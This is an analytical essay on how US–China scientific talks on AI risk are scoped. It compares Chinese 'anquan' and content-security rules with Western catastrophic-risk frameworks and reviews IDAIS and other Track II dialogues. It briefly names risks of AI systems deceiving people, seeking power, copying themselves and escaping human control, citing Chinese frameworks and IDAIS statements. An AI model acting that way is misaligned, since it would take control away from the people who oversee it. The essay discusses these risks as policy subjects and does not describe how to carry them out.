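# Limiting US–China scientific talks on AI to catastrophic risk, and leaving political content out

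## What "AI safety" covers in China and the West, and who talks to whom

In English, "AI safety" commonly means the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Chinese officials and scientists use a term that translators usually render the same way, and experts from China, the United States and other Western countries have held unofficial talks under that heading for several years. However, the two terms differ in scope. A chatbot that answers a question about a banned political subject fails a safety requirement under Chinese rules, but not under most Western safety frameworks. If the same chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, experts from both sides will call that a safety failure.

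Some of the talks, especially the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), cover only catastrophic risk and leave out political content. Catastrophic risk here means harm on the scale of a society or larger, from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks or from AI systems that people can no longer control. Anyone setting or judging such an agenda first needs to know what each side counts as safety and what standing the other side's participants have.

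In the West, the clearest written definitions come from companies. After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks for their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of all twelve, describes them as plans for managing catastrophic risks. The frameworks usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Some also cover harmful manipulation of people.

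Governments vary more in what they treat as AI safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that some of the national AI safety institutes founded since 2023 work mainly on privacy, bias or harmful content such as child sexual abuse material, while others put catastrophic risk first. So China and the West both police content, but it is hard to find a Western safety requirement that a model's output conform to a ruling party's doctrine.

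### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the field tend to use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour and "security" for attackers and threats to the state. A Chinese writer can make the same distinction but has to add words to do it. For example, Chinese experts circulated a bilingual statement in Paris in February 2025, which Singer and colleagues reprint. In the English version of its fifth point, the drafters call on governments to improve AI "safety", and in the next sentence they propose international "AI security" research networks. The Chinese version uses *anquan* both times.

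British and American officials have also made the English terms less clear. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which includes neither "safety" nor "security" in its name.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against attacks, an ambiguity that a good interpreter could probably resolve. Chinese regulators also use it for the security of the political order, which is a harder problem. In AI, this includes content security, which aims to prevent illegal or politically unacceptable output, including output contrary to "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve national, social and personal values.

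### Content security in Chinese rules

Content security was an early concern of Chinese AI regulation. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, and Singer and colleagues interpret the immediate priority in those years as protecting the information environment that the party manages. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, extended this aim to chatbots.

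The Interim Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Their services must uphold core socialist values and must not produce prohibited content, such as content that incites subversion of state power. Companies whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The assessments focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. The final text was milder than the draft and gave equal weight to development and *anquan*, because by mid-2023 the leadership wanted economic growth from AI.

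The Measures do not apply to a developer that builds a model but never offers it to the public. This exemption makes sense for content security, since output the public never sees cannot disturb public opinion, but it leaves a large gap in covering loss of control, because a system could escape from a laboratory before anyone released it.

In 2024, the standards committee now called the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) followed with detailed requirements. Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote them at length in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. TC260's list of main risks includes content that "violates core Socialist values", a category that covers calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, damage to national unity, and the promotion of terrorism. Providers must monitor what users type and cut off anyone who enters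 "illegal, unhealthy" information in three prompts in a row or five in one day. In the same document, TC260 sets numerical tests for a model's answers and tells providers to watch for long-term risks and be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself.

One committee wrote about both subjects for the same companies and used the same word for both. A Western reader would expect to find them in separate documents from separate agencies.

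Later rules cover a wider range of subjects, but content has so far remained the main focus. Standards for labelling AI-generated material are in effect. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes it as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that rules on companion chatbots, in force since July 2026, forbid AI partners for minors but still encourage such services in principle. A general AI law has been on the national legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the legislature has published no official draft.

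### Weapons and loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese policy also covers, in some detail, the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. The clearest example is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 released on September 15, 2025 with CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre. The framework is non-binding guidance. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare it to the US standards agency's voluntary risk framework, but say China is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster.

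The framework's drafters reason that extremists or terrorists could use AI models to learn how to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They note that developers train models on very broad data, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons, and that some systems can also retrieve documents while they answer. One remedy in the framework is to keep sensitive material from these fields out of the training data.

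*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes a passage on loss of control that could appear in a Western paper on existential risk. The framework's drafters say they cannot rule out sudden leaps in which AI systems acquire outside resources, replicate themselves, become self-aware and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". An appendix requires that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and the drafters suggest circuit breakers and a "one-click" means of control for extreme situations.

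China's framework differs in listing these dangers alongside social risks and risks from information content. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, sets out three classes of risk: those inherent in the technology, such as flawed algorithms; those that arise when people apply it; and "derivative" risks to society and the environment. The framework also lists "information content risks" separately. Jiang reports that the passage on AI vying with humanity appears among the derivative risks, near emotional dependence on chatbots, falling demand for labour, and changes in people's views on employment, childbirth and education that challenge "the traditional social order".

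The framework puts nearly thirty risks on one list without separating the catastrophic ones from the rest. It does have a five-step scale, from low risk to extremely serious, but this is based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The scale was designed for sector regulators to adapt, and it doesn't give negotiators a ready-made list of catastrophic harms.

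Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. Concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a smaller role. Sheehan and Singer see the new attention to weapons and loss of control as an attempt to think ahead about large-scale risks. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory quoted by Jiang, emphasizes the change more, saying that the new section on derivative risks goes beyond the familiar topics of harmful content and "cognitive confrontation" to humanity's long-term survival.

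Evidence from the following year is mixed. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape control but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American research institute MIRI that collected encouraging statements, so it doesn't show how often Chinese leaders say such things. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that Beijing had opened the topic for discussion but had not settled on a position.

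TC260 has since moved to version 3.0 of the framework, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in September 2026. Most published analysis is still based on version 2.0, which is no longer China's current text.

### Which Chinese bodies do what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is in charge of content security. Sheehan and Singer consider it the strongest Chinese regulator for AI, data and the internet. TC260 turns the CAC's aims into technical standards.

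In China, responsibility for catastrophic risk is less clearly assigned than responsibility for political content, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) holds part of both. The CAC guided the work on the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and oversees both bodies that released it, though experts from laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms in 2021 that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides an industry alliance through which seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version of the safety commitments that Western developers had made in Seoul.

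The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which drew up the Paris statement quoted above, is the main body representing Chinese AI safety abroad. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry, though its backers present it as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. When Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, they found no dedicated staff or budget, no testing of models by the association itself, and a website only in English. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it had government support, but it remained unclear which part of the government provided it. The association's name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

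CnAISDA appears to care about catastrophic risk. It returned to the subject while newer institutes elsewhere, such as those of France and India, were leaving loss of control out of their announcements. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on Shanghai's World AI Conference, CnAISDA also hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about CBRN misuse.

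Its member institutions run the tests. Some of their evaluations check for output that China considers harmful to its national image. Others check whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, much as a Western institute might. A Western laboratory that proposes to "compare safety evaluations" with one of these institutions could therefore receive either kind. Slides by Concordia AI on recent research show Chinese researchers paying growing attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse, beyond the older topics of toxicity, bias and content security.

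### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track I meetings are between governments, Track II meetings bring together experts who have no official mandate and speak for themselves, and Track 1.5 meetings mix officials with such experts. According to the website China-US Focus, which explains the distinction, the advantage of Track II is its flexibility, particularly on new or sensitive subjects.

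Another advantage is that governments can disown the result. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in one of the main series, says that Track II lets experts explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He adds that officials rarely have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, but they can take up the ideas they like and drop the rest.

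Chinese participants in unofficial talks tend to have closer government ties than American participants, and those ties tend to run through their current jobs. American participants are often former officials, like Edelman and his host Ryan Hass. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes the experts on both sides of another series as having close government ties. In China, academics are a main channel for policy ideas and often advise senior leaders. University presidents are generally party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national objectives.

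The best-known Chinese participants illustrate this. Fu Ying now leads a centre at Tsinghua. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has received a public letter of praise from Xi. Their concern about AI can still be sincere; Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". But their positions affect how to read a joint text they sign. Readers can probably infer a good deal from their signatures about what Beijing will tolerate, but they can infer very little about the signers' own views from silence on a subject that the party has closed.

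### The main dialogues

Yao is one of the main conveners of IDAIS, which has brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since its first meeting in Oxford in October 2023 and has issued several joint statements on extreme risks. IDAIS is close to the type of meeting covered by *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The guide focuses on meetings about catastrophic or existential risk from advanced, "misaligned" systems, whose aims diverge from what people intended. Participants in these meetings come from US and Chinese institutions, and possibly others, represent no government, and mostly have a technical background in AI.

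The talks on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University are older, dating from 2019. They mainly concern the risk of a conflict that neither government intended. Brookings participants also discuss terrorists or other non-state groups using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks, a concern that overlaps with IDAIS. But the Brookings–Tsinghua agenda includes military systems that might misread a signal in a crisis, even if those systems are neither very advanced nor misaligned.

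Another series of talks covers AI as part of the economic relationship. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round of its Track II dialogue on the digital economy. The committee convened that round in Beijing in October 2025 with the China-U.S. Green Fund, and former officials, academics and people from industry discussed semiconductors, AI, and 5G and 6G networks. The Thailand meeting of May 2024 was part of a different series, and there are others.

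Several of these dialogues use the term "AI safety", though their scopes differ. Even the narrowest scope needs further limits, because experts who discuss dangerous capabilities may spread knowledge of how to build them. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* discusses this risk at length.

### A heading without an agreed boundary

When Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, China's announcement did not specify the topics. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collected widely differing proposals that Chinese scholars published around the summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings talks, wanted narrow areas where both countries clearly share the risk. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to cover nuclear command and loss of control, but also deepfakes, employment, climate change and public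 health. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asked for a bounded scope, yet her list includes AI-enabled fraud as well as cyberattacks and nuclear red lines. She also warned against using "AI security" as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI and scientific exchange.

In Concordia AI's summaries, none of the three asks to discuss core socialist values. Political content is more likely to enter the talks through terms that sound harmless to everyone, most obviously "misuse". In the Paris statement, CnAISDA's point on misuse covers disinformation as well as terrorists and organised crime. The English version adds "the manipulation of public opinion", a phrase with no equivalent in the Chinese, which refers only to making and spreading false information. An American could also put censorship on the agenda as a safety problem by citing the UN General Assembly's 2024 description of "safe,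 secure and trustworthy" AI, which includes the protection of human rights. Wasil and Durgin count that description among the statements the two countries share.

A joint agenda headed "AI safety" might include an item on preventing misuse. One participant may think of a terrorist asking a model for help with a pathogen, another of a false rumour about a bank, and a third of a dissident drafting a leaflet. The heading alone gives the chair no agreed ground for ruling any of these out.

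## Choosing the scope of a dialogue

The organisers of a dialogue have to decide its scope themselves. Suppose a Chinese participant wants the talks to cover chatbots that spread political rumours, and an American participant considers any rule against them censorship. The two will not settle this in one meeting, but the organisers have four options. They can bracket the dispute, leaving it unsettled and off the agenda so that other work can go on. They can put it on the agenda. They can make progress on everything else conditional on settling it, which diplomats call linkage. Or they can cover it with wording vague enough for everyone to sign.

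### Four options and their costs

Leaving political content out of the talks protects the rest of the agenda. Two experts who would have spent a day arguing about censorship can spend it on pathogens, and neither has to concede anything about speech. The drawbacks fall mostly on people who aren't at the talks. A meeting that never discusses content rules does nothing for a dissident censored under them, and some observers will take the omission as acceptance of those rules.

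An open argument about political content lets each side hear the other's position first-hand, and they may find the dispute narrower than it looked. It also lets anyone who objects to censorship say so. But Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the question as a fellow at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, writes that past efforts at official US–China talks have turned into "energetic airings of grievances". In unofficial talks the argument would also be lopsided, since Chinese participants' government ties may limit what they can say, as IAPS warns.

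Linkage makes sense for a party that has something the other badly wants. An American organiser could, in principle, refuse to discuss safety methods until China relaxed its rules on chatbots. But the threat only works if the Chinese side values the talks more than the American side does, and on catastrophic risk both would lose if the talks stopped. China can also use linkage. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on climate change and several military and law-enforcement dialogues. According to IAPS, some American policymakers already complain that the United States has to make concessions just to hold dialogues with China.

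Vague wording is the quickest way to get a joint text. Both governments could probably endorse a call to prevent "malicious use" right away, and Xi Jinping used the phrase in a July 2026 speech. Kimmel objects that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently. The disagreement over definitions returns as soon as someone has to apply the terms, and that person may not have been at the meeting.

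Organisers can combine these options, and a topic they leave out of one meeting may be discussed in another. Kimmel, for instance, wants to keep export controls out of AI safety talks because economic officials already discuss them in separate channels. It helps to check whether such a channel exists before excluding a topic.

### Agreeing on a practice without agreeing on reasons

Much of the theory behind bracketing comes from law. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that judges who disagree about liberty, equality and religion manage to decide cases together by making "incompletely theorized agreements". They agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation, without trying to settle the deeper theory.

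One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. People can support the same law because they think humans have duties to nature, want stable ecosystems, or hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine. Similarly, an American researcher who fears human extinction might want a rule that no AI system may copy itself without human approval. A Chinese official might want the same rule because software that nobody controls could threaten public order and the party's hold on it. They can agree on the rule without accepting or even hearing each other's reasons.

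Sunstein also describes the reverse case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, people can agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Drafters of constitutions in Eastern Europe adopted many abstract provisions, and American legislators have created regulatory agencies with instructions to be "reasonable" or to provide "a margin of safety". People who were not party to the agreement then have to decide much of what these principles require.

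People can agree on a practice without agreeing on the reasons for it. This is easy to confuse with agreeing on a vague clause, because both leave something unsettled, but a vague clause leaves open what people will do. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, finds both useful, since abstract formulations help people to write a constitution and agreements on particular practices help them to live under one. Scientists who want to change what laboratories do next year need agreements on particular practices.

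Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how participants in a legal dispute who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. Drafters could do the same. If the two sides disagree over "misuse" in a draft, the drafters could replace it with "help in making a nerve agent" and see whether that resolves the disagreement.

However, this theory supports only part of what a narrow dialogue does. It explains how people with different reasons can agree about nerve agents. It doesn't cover censorship, because there the two sides disagree about the result as well as the reasons. One wants the chatbot to refuse a censored question, and the other wants it to answer. The case for leaving censorship off the agenda therefore has to be a practical one, that discussing it would fail or would crowd out something more useful.

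### Applying the idea to AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy. They wrote about a dispute among researchers rather than between rival states. Some of the researchers worked on present harms such as biased algorithms, while others worried about much more advanced future systems. However, Stix and Maas noted that other scholars had proposed a related idea, the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", as a basis for cooperation on AI across cultures.

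Stix and Maas set two conditions. The disagreement should look intractable, either because nobody expects to resolve it soon or because the parties lack the time to reason it through, and the parties should share an urgent practical problem. US–China talks on catastrophic risk plausibly meet both conditions, though Stix and Maas admit that others may contest judgements of urgency and intractability.

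How easily people can agree on a topic depends heavily on who is taking part. They suggest, for example, that the two camps of researchers could easily cooperate on policies against AI-enabled disinformation, since both want the public to be well informed. But disinformation would be one of the worst starting topics for a US–China meeting, because the participants would disagree about which statements are disinformation and who should decide.

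Stix and Maas also give three warnings. People who never examined their disagreement don't know where it begins, so a new development in AI can suddenly break the agreement. They also call such agreements a stopgap, and they warn that an early deal can end a conversation that might have led to a policy both parties preferred. For censorship this seems a small loss in the near term, but organisers who leave the subject out of every meeting for ten years will never learn whether anyone's position has changed.

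Finally, Stix and Maas warn against sloppy drafting. A statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development" commits them to almost nothing, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because the apparent agreement also stops people from discussing what they disagree about.

### When the practice needs the missing reasons

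When people need shared reasons to carry out a practice, an agreement on the practice alone fails. Testing AI models for chemical weapons risks is a good example. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese and American documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* and found that a Chinese state-linked think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, was testing models on hazardous chemicals. The academy filed the subject under content security, as a violation of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography, though it later renamed the category. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI instead framed the problem as weapons uplift, the added ability an AI system gives someone compared with what the internet already offers.

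An institute could call either a content-security test or an uplift test a chemical safety evaluation. But if a model repeats a fact about a toxic compound from a school textbook, a content-security test might fail it for producing prohibited material, while an uplift test would pass it because a terrorist could have found the same fact in a library. Two institutes that had agreed to "test for chemical risk" would then have to reopen the question of what the test is for.

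They could avoid this by agreeing on the test itself, including the questions, the comparison group and the score that counts as a failure. Precise rules need less theory. As Sunstein points out, people can accept a 60-mile-an-hour speed limit without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. But eventually a case will arise that nobody foresaw. Within one country, a court can decide it. Two rival states are unlikely to accept a common judge, so their experts would need a procedure for revisiting the rule.

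Persuasion is harder to separate from politics. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues collected, American companies listed it as a dangerous capability. Chinese documents rarely described it that way, although Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Drafting a joint limit on persuasive AI would mean deciding whether it is wrong for an AI system to help organise a peaceful protest. That is the kind of political question the drafters had agreed to leave out, even though the two sides' concerns make a joint limit look achievable.

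### The case that organisers made for a narrow scope

Oliver Guest, Michael Aird and Fynn Heide wrote the IAPS guide to safety dialogues in October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting. Heide now heads the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. The guide is good evidence of how people close to these talks thought about scope, but it isn't a record of IDAIS's decisions.

The three had little earlier work on safety dialogues to draw on, so they combined accounts of comparable events, handbooks on Track II diplomacy and their own experience in AI governance. The events were the Cold War Pugwash Conferences of scientists on nuclear arms control, the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They acknowledge that they did not search for comparable events systematically, that the handbooks deal mainly with violent conflict,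 and that they had limited experience of safety dialogues. They did not compare what narrow and broad dialogues had achieved, so their advice on scope is informed judgement.

The guide gives its reasons for covering only "alignment failures" in one sentence and a footnote. It argues that a somewhat narrow scope might help participants make progress, because if they had to discuss every possible harm from AI, they would only have time to engage with each one superficially. It adds that the other risks matter and that other dialogues should address them.

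This focus is much narrower than catastrophic risk as a whole. It leaves out misuse, even on a catastrophic scale, and so avoids the dispute over what counts as misuse. Organisers who add weapons and cyberattacks gain topics that governments care about, but they then have to define misuse. The guide also discourages much discussion of military uses of AI, on the ground that national security tends to make people think about winning, when the aim of the talks is to prevent accidents that would hurt everyone.

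Within this scope, Guest, Aird and Heide advise participants to work where they can agree, for example on technical questions about alignment. They think technical problems more often have a right answer that people can look for together, and that this search builds habits that help in later policy discussions. Facilitators can ask participants to set aside, for now, broader disagreements about the roles of the United States and China and the relationship between them. Guest, Aird and Heide call this a difficult trade-off because those questions are important too.

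The guide contains little to support reading that advice as a polite way of telling people to keep quiet about censorship. It doesn't mention censorship, content control or socialist values. The closest it comes is a passing reference to ideological disagreements and the remark, already quoted, about limits on what Chinese participants can say. Its stated motive is ease of progress. But an organiser who follows the advice and sticks to topics where agreement looks likely will leave censorship out, whether or not anyone was thinking about it.

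The guide also discusses agreement that comes too easily. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts about good practice for companies building advanced AI, and 98 percent supported measures such as assessing risks before release and commissioning outside audits. The survey seems to have included only Western experts, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that describing the measures abstractly had increased agreement. Guest, Aird and Heide therefore want dialogues to find out whether Chinese experts also support these measures, and then to make the measures more concrete without losing the consensus. Agreeing on concrete measures is harder than collecting signatures, and much closer to what Sunstein's judges do.

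### Topics that give nothing away

Guest returned to the choice of topics in the May 2024 IAPS brief on Track II talks, written with Zoe Williams. They looked for subjects that participants could discuss without leaking sensitive information. They worried that participants might spread dangerous know-how, or reveal how capable their own country's systems are when its government would prefer to keep that secret.

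Some safety research can spread such know-how. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model easier to steer. That reduces the risk of accidents but also makes the model more useful to its owner, which may be a rival's army. Guest and Williams prefer methods with less of this side effect, such as detecting unusual behaviour in a system. They also rate red lines, possible routes to catastrophe, and companies' safety practices as lower-risk topics. They leave open how much weight to give secrecy when it conflicts with the benefits of talking.

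Avoiding political content is a separate reason for a narrow agenda from protecting secrets, and it excludes different topics. The list of lower-risk topics includes sharing lessons from AI regulation in particular countries, and much of China's AI regulation concerns content. A session on how Chinese companies comply with content rules need not reveal any weapons secrets, so organisers who want to avoid political content can't rely on secrecy concerns to exclude it.

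*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines similar dangers in joint technical research. It considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival to catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software. Of the four research areas it compares, mechanisms for verifying claims about AI systems and shared protocols look particularly suitable. The paper does not try to estimate the benefits of each area, so a topic could pass all its tests and still do little for safety.

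Their analysis makes weapons a difficult topic, even though the two countries' fears overlap a good deal there, because tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon involve information that governments keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. This distinction offers a partial way out, because an agenda can include coordination on weapons and leave out joint testing. For example, two laboratories could each promise to test their models for help with pathogens, and report that they had done so, without exchanging any test questions.

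### Searching documents for common ground

Another way to choose topics is to look for what the two countries already agree on. Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents from governments and companies in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Researchers read each one line by line in the original language and tagged passages using a taxonomy adapted from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which gave them 430 quotations. Two of the researchers then independently graded how closely the countries' positions matched on each subject, and settled any differences between their grades by discussion.

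A "strong" grade meant most or all of the material showed the same understanding on both sides. "Moderate" meant some overlap with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
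| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement on risks concerns ordinary product quality. "Dangerous capabilities", the category closest to the IDAIS agenda, received only a moderate grade for agreement, which averages out some large differences between risks. Overlap was quite strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On self-replication and escape from human control, the researchers found some Chinese concern but far more discussion in the United States. Organisers who chose topics purely by existing agreement would end up with a meeting about reliable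 software. They would include loss of control only if they also considered the subject important.

The grades warrant some caution. The team relied on expertise and review, and did not formally measure whether different coders would tag the same passage the same way. Some of the documents are also out of date. In 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of its safety standard and removed the mention from a later draft, but its 2025 framework discusses such weapons in detail. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from executive-branch documents. Many of those came from the Biden order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded.

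*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., 2025) left out topics that would be "deemed too sensitive, or linked to existing tensions", as its version for policymakers explains. That is a sensible way to plan a first meeting, but it can't measure how much the two countries disagree, because it excludes the worst disagreements.

The choice of risks in the taxonomy also affects how much agreement appears. It lists eight risks, excluding content security, and seven reached at least moderate overlap. If the researchers had added content security and two or three other disputed subjects, the proportion would have fallen even though neither government's position had changed. Organisers can use "seven out of eight" as evidence that there is enough to talk about, but a briefing should not present it as the level of US–China agreement on AI safety.

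Siddiqui and colleagues say that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable, and they report that Chinese evaluations concentrate more on politically sensitive content than on capabilities relevant to national security. They still recommend that the two governments discuss which dangerous capabilities to test for and where the critical thresholds lie.

### Asking people who have negotiated

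Kimmel polled thirteen people with experience of the talks and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on Track II talks or AI safety. Each rated twelve possible topics for government talks on two scales from 1 to 5, one for feasibility and one for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

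Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but the officials doubted that most of it could happen. They rated only two topics above 50 percent feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement with China, and the use of new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II and safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

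When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. He thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. The list resembles the weapons part of the IDAIS agenda.

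Kimmel writes that "the two sides will never agree" on censorship. He wants Washington to prepare countermeasures at home, promote American AI systems abroad, and use the talks for risks that threaten both countries. This is his judgement as a former diplomat, and he doesn't present it as a result of the poll. "Never" may be too strong, but an organiser can leave censorship out of next year's meeting as long as the two sides won't agree on it by then.

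The poll is weak evidence. Kimmel found the officials among his professional contacts, and the other respondents through contacts and referrals. No Chinese officials took part, so the feasibility scores reflect American guesses about what Beijing would accept. The sample was also small. If his percentages are a simple conversion of the 1-to-5 scale, one official changing a score by one point would move the group's result by between three and four percentage points, enough to push a borderline topic across the 50 percent line. Kimmel also asked about talks between governments, and a topic that officials consider hopeless there may still suit unofficial talks between scientists.

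Kimmel also took some of his topics from the report by Siddiqui and colleagues, who had already removed the most sensitive ones. Siddiqui worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and was also one of the two lead authors of the study with Bucknall. The people who recommend a narrow scope read one another's work and sometimes share an employer. They may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent publications would be.

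An organiser can correct for some of this by starting from a longer list of everything that either side calls *anquan* or AI safety, and recording why each item was dropped. The reason might be too little time, too much secrecy or no prospect of agreement. The first two may stop applying if a later meeting has more time or the secret becomes public, but an item dropped because nobody expected agreement will stay off the list until somebody asks again.

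## What the five IDAIS statements include and omit

IDAIS has issued a joint statement after each of its five meetings. Loss of control is the only risk that appears in all five. Misinformation appears only in the first. None of the statements mentions political content, surveillance or discrimination.

Four scientists started the series: Andrew Yao; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also holds the Turing Award; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The research organisation FAR.AI ran the first meeting, according to its announcement *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has hosted the others with local partners.

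| Meeting | Hosts | Main risks | Main requests | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | FAR.AI, a Berkeley research centre and the Ditchley Foundation | Terrorist weapons, misinformation, escape from human control | Registration of advanced models, outside audits, rapid shutdown, a third of AI research budgets for safety | Governments and developers |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI | The five red lines described below | National rules that enforce the red lines, with market access tied to them | Governments and developers |
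| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute | Loss of control, malicious use | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification | Mainly states |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems, escape from human control | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines, research on systems that are safe by design | Developers and the international community |
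| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors | Stronger infrastructure, tests before release, access controls, screening of DNA orders | States, especially the US and China, and developers |

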